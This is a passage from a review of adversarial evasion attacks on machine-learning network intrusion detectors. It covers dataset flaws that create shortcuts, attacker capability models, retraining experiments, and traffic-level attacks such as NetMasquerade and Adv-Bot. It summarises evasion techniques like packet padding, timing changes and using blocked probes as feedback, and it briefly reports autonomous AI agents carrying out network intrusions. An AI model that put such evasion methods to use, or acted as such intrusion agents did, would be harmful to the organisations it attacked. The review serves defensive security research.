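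They also inspected the traffic by hand. Of 67 attack classes across the five datasets, 41 had a fault that affected most of their flows, and only ten had none. The most common fault was repetitive traffic, in 22 classes, followed by artefacts of the simulation or feature extraction, in 16.

### Fragments and failed attacks in CIC-IDS2017

CIC-IDS2017 has had the closest scrutiny. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, examined the packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter. The program closes a flow at the first FIN flag, but a TCP connection ends only when both sides have sent one. The last packets of the connection, usually two, therefore become a separate flow with the same label as the original. These extra flows make up 25.9% of the dataset.

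The dataset's creators also labelled every flow between attacker and victim during an attack as malicious, even if the attacker sent no data in it. Engelen and colleagues rejoined the fragments, relabelled the empty flows as "attempted", and trained a random forest on each version of the dataset. The table gives the number of flows and the F1 score for some classes.

| Attack | Original flows | Fragments rejoined | Empty flows removed | F1, original | F1, final |
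|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Bot | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Across all attack classes, rejoining the fragments reduced the number of malicious flows by a fifth, from about 557,000 to 443,000. Experiments on the original files therefore perturb many records that contain only the end of a connection. Getting a classifier to label one of these records benign raises the evasion rate without hiding an attack.

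DoS Hulk, a tool meant to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, generated 41% of the malicious flows in the original CIC-IDS2017. The version used for the dataset sent requests to close each connection, so the attack was ineffective. Engelen and colleagues advise against using the class for its intended purpose.

The Bot class is the clearest case of a shortcut. Infected machines tried to connect to their controller, which refused two-thirds of the attempts. The forest learned to recognise the RST flag, which aborts a connection, so it detected failed connections instead of botnet traffic. A feature-space attack that sets the RST count to 0 would remove this signal, and so would a bot that connected successfully. The forest missed 55% of the Bot flows even without perturbation.

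For the fragments, the forest used features such as header length and initial window size (how much data a machine offers to accept at the start of a connection). These features differ between attack tools for reasons unrelated to the attack. The forest's overall accuracy was still 99% on all three versions.

Later audits found more errors in CIC-IDS2017. Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes*, report out-of-order packets, duplicated packets and unlabelled attacks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found further mistakes in how the dataset's creators ran the attacks, computed the features and assigned the labels. Liu's team rebuilt the dataset and its 2018 successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. According to FKIE-CAD's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018* entry, simulation artefacts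 make detection artificially easy in the successor too.

Correcting CIC-IDS2017 doesn't make its traffic more varied. Engelen and colleagues' final version has about 159,000 port-scan flows. Zaro dropped the addresses and ports from Liu and colleagues' version and then removed exact duplicates, which left 7,695 port-scan flows. A random sample that keeps the duplicates would test the same port-scan record about 20 times. Because identical records all evade or all fail, repetition pushes a class's evasion rate towards 0% or 100%. In the original files, port scans, Hulk and a distributed flood make up 93% of the malicious flows, so these three kinds of repetitive traffic largely determine the overall evasion rate.

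A random training/test split can also put near-copies on both sides, which can make a detector look more robust than it is. Zaro repeated the experiment on the corrected data, training on the earliest 70% of each attack family and testing on the rest. The table gives detection rates with attack budgets of up to 0.2.

| Detector | Unaltered, random split | Under attack, random split | Unaltered, split by time | Under attack, split by time |
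|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 96.2% | 80.3% |

The convolutional network's evasion rate rose from 9% to 20%. Only about four percentage points of the increase came from attacks that it now missed even without perturbation.

### Time-to-live values and a test set from 1998

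UNSW-NB15 records the time-to-live of packets in each direction. The recorded value depends on the sending machine's settings and on how many routers the packet has passed through. In a test bed where the attacks come from particular machines, a classifier can use this value to identify the machine instead of the behaviour.

In each run of Merzouk's poisoning experiment, one participant in ten trained the model to treat the highest value of a chosen feature as benign. Merzouk then gave the test attacks that value. This worked for most features, with a median evasion rate of 67%. It worked least well for `sttl`, `dttl` and `ct_state_ttl`, which are all based on time-to-live, and `sttl` reached only 17%. This is probably because high values mark attacks so consistently in the other nine participants' records that one participant couldn't outweigh them. The evidence is indirect. A direct test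 would set `sttl` to a typical benign value in every attack and count how many evade detection.

NSL-KDD is harder to audit because it comes without packets, so most of the evidence concerns the traffic it was derived from. Rosay and colleagues date the first critical review to 2000. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) lists two known artefacts of the 1998 to 2000 recordings: an unnaturally even distribution of hosts, and background traffic without damaged or unusual packets. The second could easily give classifiers a shortcut, because NSL-KDD's `wrong_fragment` column counts faulty packet fragments. If ordinary traffic contained none, any value above zero would indicate an attack, and setting it to zero would remove that sign.

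The gap between NSL-KDD's training and test traffic affects evasion rates more directly. Before any perturbation, Merzouk and colleagues' network missed a quarter of the malicious records in the official test set, which includes 14 attack types absent from the training data. Detectors tested on records held out from the training file, as Abou Khamis and Matrawy's apparently were, start with an accuracy of at least 96%. Baseline performance can therefore differ by more than 20 percentage points between two papers that both use NSL-KDD.

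### How few features are enough

A detector can do well on these datasets with a small part of its input. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, ranked the features of detectors trained on the three datasets and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then retrained classifiers on the top-ranked ones. Discarding 85% to 90% of the input columns lowered the median weighted F1 score by less than one percentage point. On an encoded NSL-KDD record, that would leave 12 to 18 columns. A detector with all the columns may still use many that carry the same information, so the result doesn't prove that it relies on only a few.

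It is hard to find out which features a detector relies on. One tool, LIME, makes many altered copies of a record and measures how the detector's score changes. In six of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' twelve tests, including all three on UNSW-NB15, LIME gave the same top features on every run. When they made the copies obey protocol rules, the average overlap between runs fell from 1 to 0.575. On NSL-KDD, the feature rankings from LIME and another tool, SHAP, were almost uncorrelated (−0.14) for the same kind of network. A list of "most important features" is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than changing the feature and checking the label, as Merzouk did.

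### The same attack on corrected data

If errors in the data made the detectors easy to evade, correcting them should make evasion harder. In *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024) ran the same attack on four tree ensembles trained on the original CIC-IDS2017, a corrected version, and HIKARI, a 2021 dataset that includes background traffic from a working network. All four used 24 timing-related features. One of them, the Explainable Boosting Machine, adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

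The attack, from *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, altered the malicious records for up to 15 rounds, stopping early if the classifier labelled all of them benign. The table gives detection rates before and after the attack.

| Detector | Original CIC-IDS2017 | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | HIKARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 88.6% → 0.01% | 99.9% → 0.01% | 71.8% → 0.01% |
| XGBoost | 88.9% → 0.03% | 99.9% → 0.01% | 71.9% → 0.17% |
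| LightGBM | 88.1% → 0.05% | 99.8% → 0.03% | 72.1% → 0.01% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 87.9% → 0.01% | 99.8% → 0.11% | 72.0% → 14.9% |

The corrections made unaltered attacks much easier to detect but gave practically no protection against altered ones, so labelling errors and fragments can't be the whole cause of the fragility. But the attack had no limit on how far it could change a flow, and when it reduces every detector's score to zero, the comparison can't show whether the corrected data forced it to make larger changes. It also altered the gaps between the server's packets, and its original paper presents a flow with contradictory packet counts as valid.

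Vitorino and colleagues see some benefit in the corrected data because the Explainable Boosting Machine kept a precision of 31%, compared with almost zero on the original. But it caught only about one altered attack in a thousand. They make a similar argument for XGBoost on HIKARI, citing a precision of 58% to say that it detected more than half of the altered attacks. The published rates are consistent with XGBoost raising about 12 alarms and correctly detecting seven of some 4,000 attacks.

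They also tested detectors trained on slightly altered attacks. The evasion attack lowered the random forest's detection rate from 74.3% to 74.1% on the original data and from 99.2% to 99.1% on the corrected data. LightGBM's rate fell three percentage points on the original data and 13 on the corrected data, while the Explainable Boosting Machine's fell 17 and five. The corrections raised all four detectors' rates before the attack but had no consistent effect on how much the attack lowered them.

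Zaro's random forest and XGBoost still detected more than 99% of the altered records on a corrected version of the same traffic. Differences in the attack, the features and the alarm threshold together moved a random forest's detection rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. No known correction to the data has changed the rate that much.

Shortcuts may have helped Zaro's detectors resist evasion. The detectors had learned narrow patterns, so when Zaro left one attack family out of the training data, XGBoost detected on average only 40% of that family's flows and the convolutional network 26%. Yet XGBoost was almost impossible to evade within the budget. A narrow pattern makes a detector easy to fool only if the attacker is allowed to change the features in it, and Zaro's attacks could not change TCP flags or initial window sizes, which had both served as shortcuts in the original dataset. Freezing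 such features can therefore produce a low evasion rate even for a detector that has learned little about attacks.

No one seems to have run the same attack with the same budget on both versions of CIC-IDS2017, or to have made a similar comparison for NSL-KDD or UNSW-NB15.

### Would a detector trained on real traffic be harder to evade?

Real traffic would lack some of these weaknesses. An organisation's ordinary traffic includes rejected connections and damaged packets, so a detector trained on it couldn't treat every RST flag as a sign of a bot. The CON state would also be a poor sign of benign traffic on a network where attackers routinely complete their connections.

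But real networks have regularities of their own. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes four detectors trained on data from the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Trustee, a tool that approximates a trained model with a readable decision tree, produced the same top branches for all four, and those branches used time-to-live. Almost all the machines that generated benign traffic had the same time-to-live value because the network's layout was flat. After the researchers collected new data to remove this shortcut, the models relied on the server's initial window size instead, and the researchers had to change the collection again. An organisation that trains a detector once on its own traffic and measures only its accuracy could easily keep such a shortcut without knowing it.

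More varied traffic might even make evasion easier, because when benign records cover more of the feature space, an attack needs less change to resemble one of them. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) found that, with several defences in place, five black-box attacks succeeded on CIC-IDS2017 only when disguising infiltration traffic. The defences worked less well on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which is also a laboratory dataset. The thesis attributes this to less diverse traffic in CIC-IDS2017, which makes that dataset easier to learn. However, Zaro's undefended convolutional network did slightly better on the newer dataset, with 96.3% detection under attack compared with 90.9% on CIC-IDS2017.

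HIKARI comes closest to real conditions, and its results also suggest that realism doesn't help the defender. The four detectors trained on it missed 28% of the attacks before any perturbation. Training on perturbed attacks protected all four less well than it had on either version of CIC-IDS2017, and LightGBM's detection rate still fell from 72% to 16%. Vitorino and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the newer attacks, but the background traffic also changed, and their experiment can't separate the two effects.

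## What an attacker on a real network could know and do

Even with better datasets, these experiments would give the attacker more access than a real intruder has. A researcher can read the feature vector and the model's weights and rerun the attack until the label changes, while an intruder can only send packets and may never learn which label the detector gave them.

### Five powers over a detector

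In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) sort what an attacker might know and do into five powers. They assume that the attacker already controls at least one device inside the network and wants to extend that control without being noticed.

| Power over | Strongest form | What an intruder can realistically get |
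|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reading and altering the records | No access |
| Features | Knowing every column | Some columns, by informed guesswork |
| Model | Knowing its type and weights | No knowledge |
| Output | Seeing the label for any number of inputs | Nothing, or a few uncertain answers |
| Input | Editing the feature vector | Changing the traffic |

These ratings depend largely on where an organisation keeps each part of the system. The model and its training data sit on closely guarded machines, or with the vendor if the organisation bought the detector. Alerts appear on a console that only administrators can open. An attacker who had broken into any of these systems would have simpler ways to hide than calculating a perturbation. The features are easier to guess because flow detectors all summarise the same kind of traffic, and most of them probably use durations, packet counts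 and byte counts.

The most realistic attacker in this scheme changes real traffic, knows some of the features, and has neither training data nor feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues also classified the attacks published up to March 2021. Their list contains 35 evasion scenarios:

- In 17, the attacker knows the whole model, as in Warzyński and Kołaczek's and Wang's experiments.
- In 12, the attacker sees the detector's output, and seven of these set no limit on the number of queries.
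- In 30, the attack edits features instead of traffic.
- In 18, the researchers didn't check that the altered records were still possible and malicious.

Only the scenario in Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019) has all the features of the realistic attacker. They altered the traffic that reached detectors trained on CIC-IDS2017, and the detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%. That is a serious loss, but far from the near-total evasion common in white-box experiments. Wu and colleagues (2019) also changed packets, but their attacker received feedback from the detector. Almost 80% of their altered botnet traffic evaded detection after dozens of queries, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider few enough to escape attention.

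### The argument that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy asked whether attacks had become more realistic since then. They searched five databases for evasion papers published from 2022 onwards and used them to build an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the conditions for reaching it. The attacker can take either of two main branches, one through the feature vector and one through the packets.

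An attacker who changes the feature vector directly needs access to it, knowledge of which features can change, and up-to-date knowledge of the model. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this approach highly impractical because the vector exists only inside the detection system. Changing packets is easier to start, since attackers control their own packets, but it involves most of the same difficulties. The altered packets must also travel correctly and still do harm, and the attacker has to work out which packets will produce the desired features. Side effects on other features can make detection more likely.

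elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that an outsider can't query a detector that reports only to its administrators. Some papers avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has taken control of the detection system. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could find an evasion by trial and error, without gradients, and that the problem would no longer be one of machine learning.

Researchers usually edit feature vectors as a stand-in for changing traffic, so an intruder's lack of access to the vector says little about whether an attack is feasible. The attack is feasible only if some traffic would produce the edited values and an attacker could find it. Audits of perturbed records suggest that for many published examples no such traffic exists.

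Some limits on what an attacker can change also depend on the type of attack. elShehaby and Matrawy treat the features of replies as ones the attacker can't change, because the victim's machine determines them. This is true of a port scan, but when a bot reports to its controller, the attacker controls the machines at both ends and can change the replies too.

Their review identified three routes that might work in practice, each with an example:

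- **Blind changes.** In *When Adversarial Perturbations Meet Concept Drift*, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) padded packets with 1 to 100 random bytes, using no knowledge of the detector. The padding can backfire and make the traffic easier to detect, and some changes had no statistically significant effect.
- **Indirect signs.** Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) inferred a detector's behaviour from response times, dropped packets and processor load. These signs also vary with ordinary network conditions, and collecting them takes a long time, which raises the risk of discovery. Reading the processor load would normally require access to the machine, so this attacker may not be an outsider.
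- **A surrogate trained on similar data.** The example is Adv-Bot, a 2023 attack on botnet detectors. elShehaby and Matrawy object that its attacker holds half of the target's dataset, which nobody could collect just by listening to traffic.

They consider blind changes the most practical of the three routes because they require no knowledge and no queries, although they aren't guaranteed to help. They say that any of the three routes could still do serious damage, and they don't claim that learned detectors are safe.

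### What retraining did to the attacks

Most experiments attack a model that never changes, but an organisation would probably retrain its detector as its traffic changed. elShehaby and Matrawy tested how retraining affects an attack. They trained a plain neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017. For each new day in the dataset, they retrained the detectors on a random sample of all the records so far, without adding any perturbed records.

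They ran FGSM, PGD and BIM with gradients from the first day's model, then tried the same gradients against the models from one and two days later. The attacker had full knowledge of the original model and direct access to the features. They reasoned that if the simplest form of retraining weakened even this attacker, it should also help against less powerful ones.

The table shows the results for PGD. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

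| Detector | Measure | Before attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Detection rate | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Plain network | False alarm rate | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Convolutional network | Detection rate | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Convolutional network | False alarm rate | 0.6% | 75% | 11% | 4% |
| Support vector machine | Detection rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
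| Support vector machine | False alarm rate | 0.4% | 70% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Retraining cut the plain network's evasion rate from about 50% to 10%, and the rate was 14% on the following day. Few attacks evaded the convolutional network even before retraining. Its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4% mainly because elShehaby and Matrawy also perturbed the benign records, three-quarters of which then raised an alarm. Most of its recovery therefore came from a drop in false alarms, which no intruder would have wanted to cause.

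After one day, the support vector machine's scores under all three attacks had recovered to their pre-attack values, to three decimal places. This is surprising because the previous day's model is in effect a surrogate for the current one, trained on much of the same data, and FGSM and PGD transferred well between models in Alatawi's experiment.

The dataset may explain part of the difference. Its creators ran different attacks on different days, so one day of retraining could add whole attack types and move the decision boundary further than an ordinary day's traffic on a working network would. elShehaby and Matrawy don't state epsilon, so the perturbations may also have been small. Retraining the detectors on the same day's data with a new random start would have shown how much of the protection came from the new traffic.

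The experiment shows that an attack computed once can lose effectiveness within a day, but not that retraining stops an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker could update the surrogate, or push each record further past the boundary in case the boundary moves. elShehaby and Matrawy note that an update can also make a model vulnerable to inputs it used to classify correctly. They expect retraining to make little difference to blind changes, which don't depend on the gradient.

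### Ways around the obstacles

An attacker who can't query the target's detector may be able to buy the same product. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the attacker could then test it in a private laboratory, unobserved and with no limit on queries. The attacker would first have to find out which product the target uses, pay for it, and imitate the target's network and settings. They consider this feasible only for skilled and highly motivated attackers. If each customer's detector also learns from that customer's own traffic, the purchased copy won't match the target's exactly, but it is probably still a good surrogate.

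A detector that runs on users' own computers is much more exposed than a network detector. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how researchers tested webpages against the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser until they had worked out its algorithm and most important features. The researchers then disguised a phishing page so that its score dropped from 0.99 to 0.45. A network detector normally runs on a protected server, where outsiders can't test it like this.

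An attacker could also learn about a model through a leak. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of evasion research, describes a leak at the facial recognition company Clearview AI that could have let an attacker download information about its models. If an attacker stole a network detector, white-box attacks on it would be realistic, at least until the owner retrained it.

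An attacker can also gain part of the knowledge they need by guessing which features the classifier uses. CICFlowMeter and Argus are freely available, so an attacker can run them on test traffic and see the feature values they produce. It is harder to find out how the target selects and scales those values. A defender can also choose features that are difficult for attackers to change, as elShehaby and Matrawy proposed in earlier work.

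Detectors that block traffic are the strongest counterexample to the claim that outsiders get no feedback. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector that sits in the path of incoming traffic and drops whatever it labels malicious. If the target machine answers, the traffic got through, so the attacker learns the label without seeing the detector's console. The paper's attack, NetMasquerade, uses only this signal and does not need the model, its features or its training data.

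Apruzzese and colleagues had anticipated this route. They agree that automatic blocking is common, but note that the attacker must know that the detector controls the blocking and acts on this particular traffic. A missing reply can also have other causes, such as a firewall rule. Liu and colleagues tested how such errors affect the attack by making some of the feedback wrong. With 5% of it wrong, the success rate fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and with 30% wrong it fell further but did not collapse.

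The number of probes an attacker needs is a bigger difficulty. Against one detector, NetMasquerade reached 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. Liu and colleagues say that this volume is below the level at which common security products report a scan. But the detector has labelled every blocked probe malicious, and an administrator who reads the logs could notice hundreds of them. The argument that outsiders get no feedback therefore holds for a detector that only raises alerts, but it is much weaker for one that blocks traffic automatically and whose logs nobody reads.

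Retraining also gives less protection against an attacker who gets this kind of feedback. NetMasquerade usually finished training within an hour in the laboratory, so a detector retrained once a day might stay unchanged long enough for an attacker to learn to evade it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a fixed decision boundary, and suggest randomly varying the detector's model as a defence.

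### Results from altered traffic

Liu and colleagues sent the altered packets through a real network card to six detectors in their laboratory. The traffic came from recordings of 12 attacks, including scans, floods, botnets and web attacks. NetMasquerade's average success rate was 96.65%, and its averages for the individual detectors ranged from 92% to 99%. (The text gives 99.1% for one detector, Kitsune, but only the 91.8% in the results table fits the overall average.)

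One of the six, a neural network fed with CICFlowMeter features, closely resembles the detectors in the feature-space experiments. It missed 96% of the altered flows. Spam was the hardest traffic to disguise, with a success rate of 75%.

The same experiment included simpler attacks that made random changes without feedback. Random timing let between 11% and 22% of flows past the six detectors, and adding extra packets raised this to between 39% and 53%. Random changes can therefore be quite useful to an attacker, although they succeeded less than 1% of the time for some combinations of attack and detector.

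Liu and colleagues obtained these results in a laboratory, not by attacking a working organisation. They checked that the two floods kept roughly their original bandwidth, but not that each attack succeeded against a victim. Their success rate also includes any flows that the detector would have missed even if the flows had not been changed.

Adv-Bot started from recorded botnet traffic. In *Adv-Bot*, a summary of the work, co-creator Debatty (2023) says the aim was traffic that avoids detection but still performs all its malicious functions, and concludes that fooling the detectors is entirely possible. Adv-Bot's lead researcher has since published figures for a similar attack in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026), which trained surrogates on two datasets from internet-connected devices and changed only the duration, the packets sent and the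 bytes sent.

The average detection rate fell from above 90% before the attack to between 49% and 64%, depending on the target. Some types of attack went almost undetected. Detection of backdoor traffic, for example, dropped from over 90% to under 10% on all four targets. Many of the changes were small, with average differences in duration of about a second or less.

Debicha and colleagues describe the attacker as an outsider who builds a similar network from public information. But in the experiment, the attacker's data was half of the same dataset, so elShehaby and Matrawy's objection to Adv-Bot applies here too. The method also appears to edit feature values rather than packets, though it picks features an attacker could plausibly control.

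Set beside the feature-space results, the rates overlap:

| Experiment | What the attack changed | What the attacker had | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merzouk, BIM | Feature vector | The whole model | 7% to 99% |
| Alatawi | Feature vector | A surrogate trained on the same data | 56% on average |
| Debicha and colleagues | Three controllable features | A surrogate and half the dataset | 36% to 51% |
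| Aiken and Scott-Hayward | Traffic | Some of the features | About 30% |
| Wu and colleagues | Traffic | Some of the features and dozens of queries | Almost 80% |
| Liu and colleagues, NetMasquerade | Traffic | Signs of blocking | 92% to 99% |

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) states that feature-space success rates systematically overestimate what an attacker can achieve with traffic. With the same target and limits on the change, the traffic-space rate can't be higher than the feature-space rate, because every change to the traffic produces a feature vector but many feature vectors correspond to no traffic. A published traffic-space rate can still be higher than a feature-space rate measured under different conditions. For example, NetMasquerade has no epsilon limiting how much it changes each feature, and it learns from the target itself, so it can succeed more often than an attack that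 knows the model but may change each feature by only 0.1. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* also cites another attack, on live flows, that evaded most of the classifiers in its tests at least 64.2% of the time.

An attack's success rate can also fall when calculated flows are sent over a real network. *NetGuise* (2026) reports a success rate of 80.1% after replaying altered flows through an emulated network, and attributes the drop from its results without replay to timing errors of about two milliseconds. Its targets seem to be classifiers that identify which application produced the traffic, so the figure is only indirect evidence about intrusion detectors.

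Feature-space experiments remain common because they are much easier to run. For example, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) alters feature values in a version of UNSW-NB15 and keeps them within plausible limits, but acknowledges that a real attacker may not be able to produce those values.

### Evidence from working systems

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. Such incidents might have appeared by now if attackers commonly used calculated perturbations to get into real networks.

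In July 2022, a commercial deep-learning detector of phishing websites could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. A small subset of the rest contained evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

This sample could easily have missed the most successful attacks, because it consisted of pages close to the decision boundary. Attacks such as DeepFool would show up there, but a page pushed well into the benign region would have received a confident "benign" label and never reached the experts. The finding is therefore good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more elaborate.

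Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the absence of gradient attacks mainly to cost. Real attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and they have to defeat a whole system, not just the learned model. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers, and the outer ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries.

The number of queries, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, captures little of it, as a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors showed. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the method with more queries. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on attack algorithms.

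In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, only three respondents (2.1%) described an evasion attack when asked whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. The survey covered machine learning in general, so it is weak evidence about network detectors in particular. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* also cites surveys in which practitioners were unaware of such attacks or unconcerned about them.

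However, low concern about attacks does not mean that the risk is low. Interviews with 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) found that practitioners lacked the tools to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their models. Such organisations would report few evasions even if many occurred.

Most recorded cases involve other kinds of detector. For example, PromptRiskDB, an unofficial catalogue of AI incidents, has an entry titled *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which concerns a commercial phishing detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

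Recent news covers automated attacks more than classifier evasion. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that attackers have adopted AI-powered frameworks such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as key tools. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks campaigns in which autonomous AI agents carried out intrusions. The agents left distinctive traces and used standard tools, which fits the argument that attackers rarely need anything more sophisticated. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a human or AI agent using calculated perturbations against a deployed network detector.

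The lack of reports makes it unlikely that such attacks are both common and easy to recognise. It doesn't show that they never happen, because a successful evasion raises no alert. Investigators who later discover the intrusion will see that the detector missed it, but detectors miss ordinary attacks too. To tell whether the attacker altered the traffic deliberately to evade the detector, they would need the original traffic, the model as it was at the time of the attack, and perhaps the attacker's software. If 100 such attacks had taken place and each had a 1% chance of being recognised and published, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no reports.

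It is also unclear how many organisations use a supervised flow classifier as a main line of defence. If few do, attackers have had little reason to develop ways to evade one, and the lack of incidents is better evidence of limited deployment than of robustness. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

The cost argument could also soon be out of date. A practitioner quoted on the poster for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* said that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious marks, rather than the optimisation. AI agents that write and test software could make that engineering much cheaper, although the campaigns Dekel and Fakterman describe relied on existing tools.
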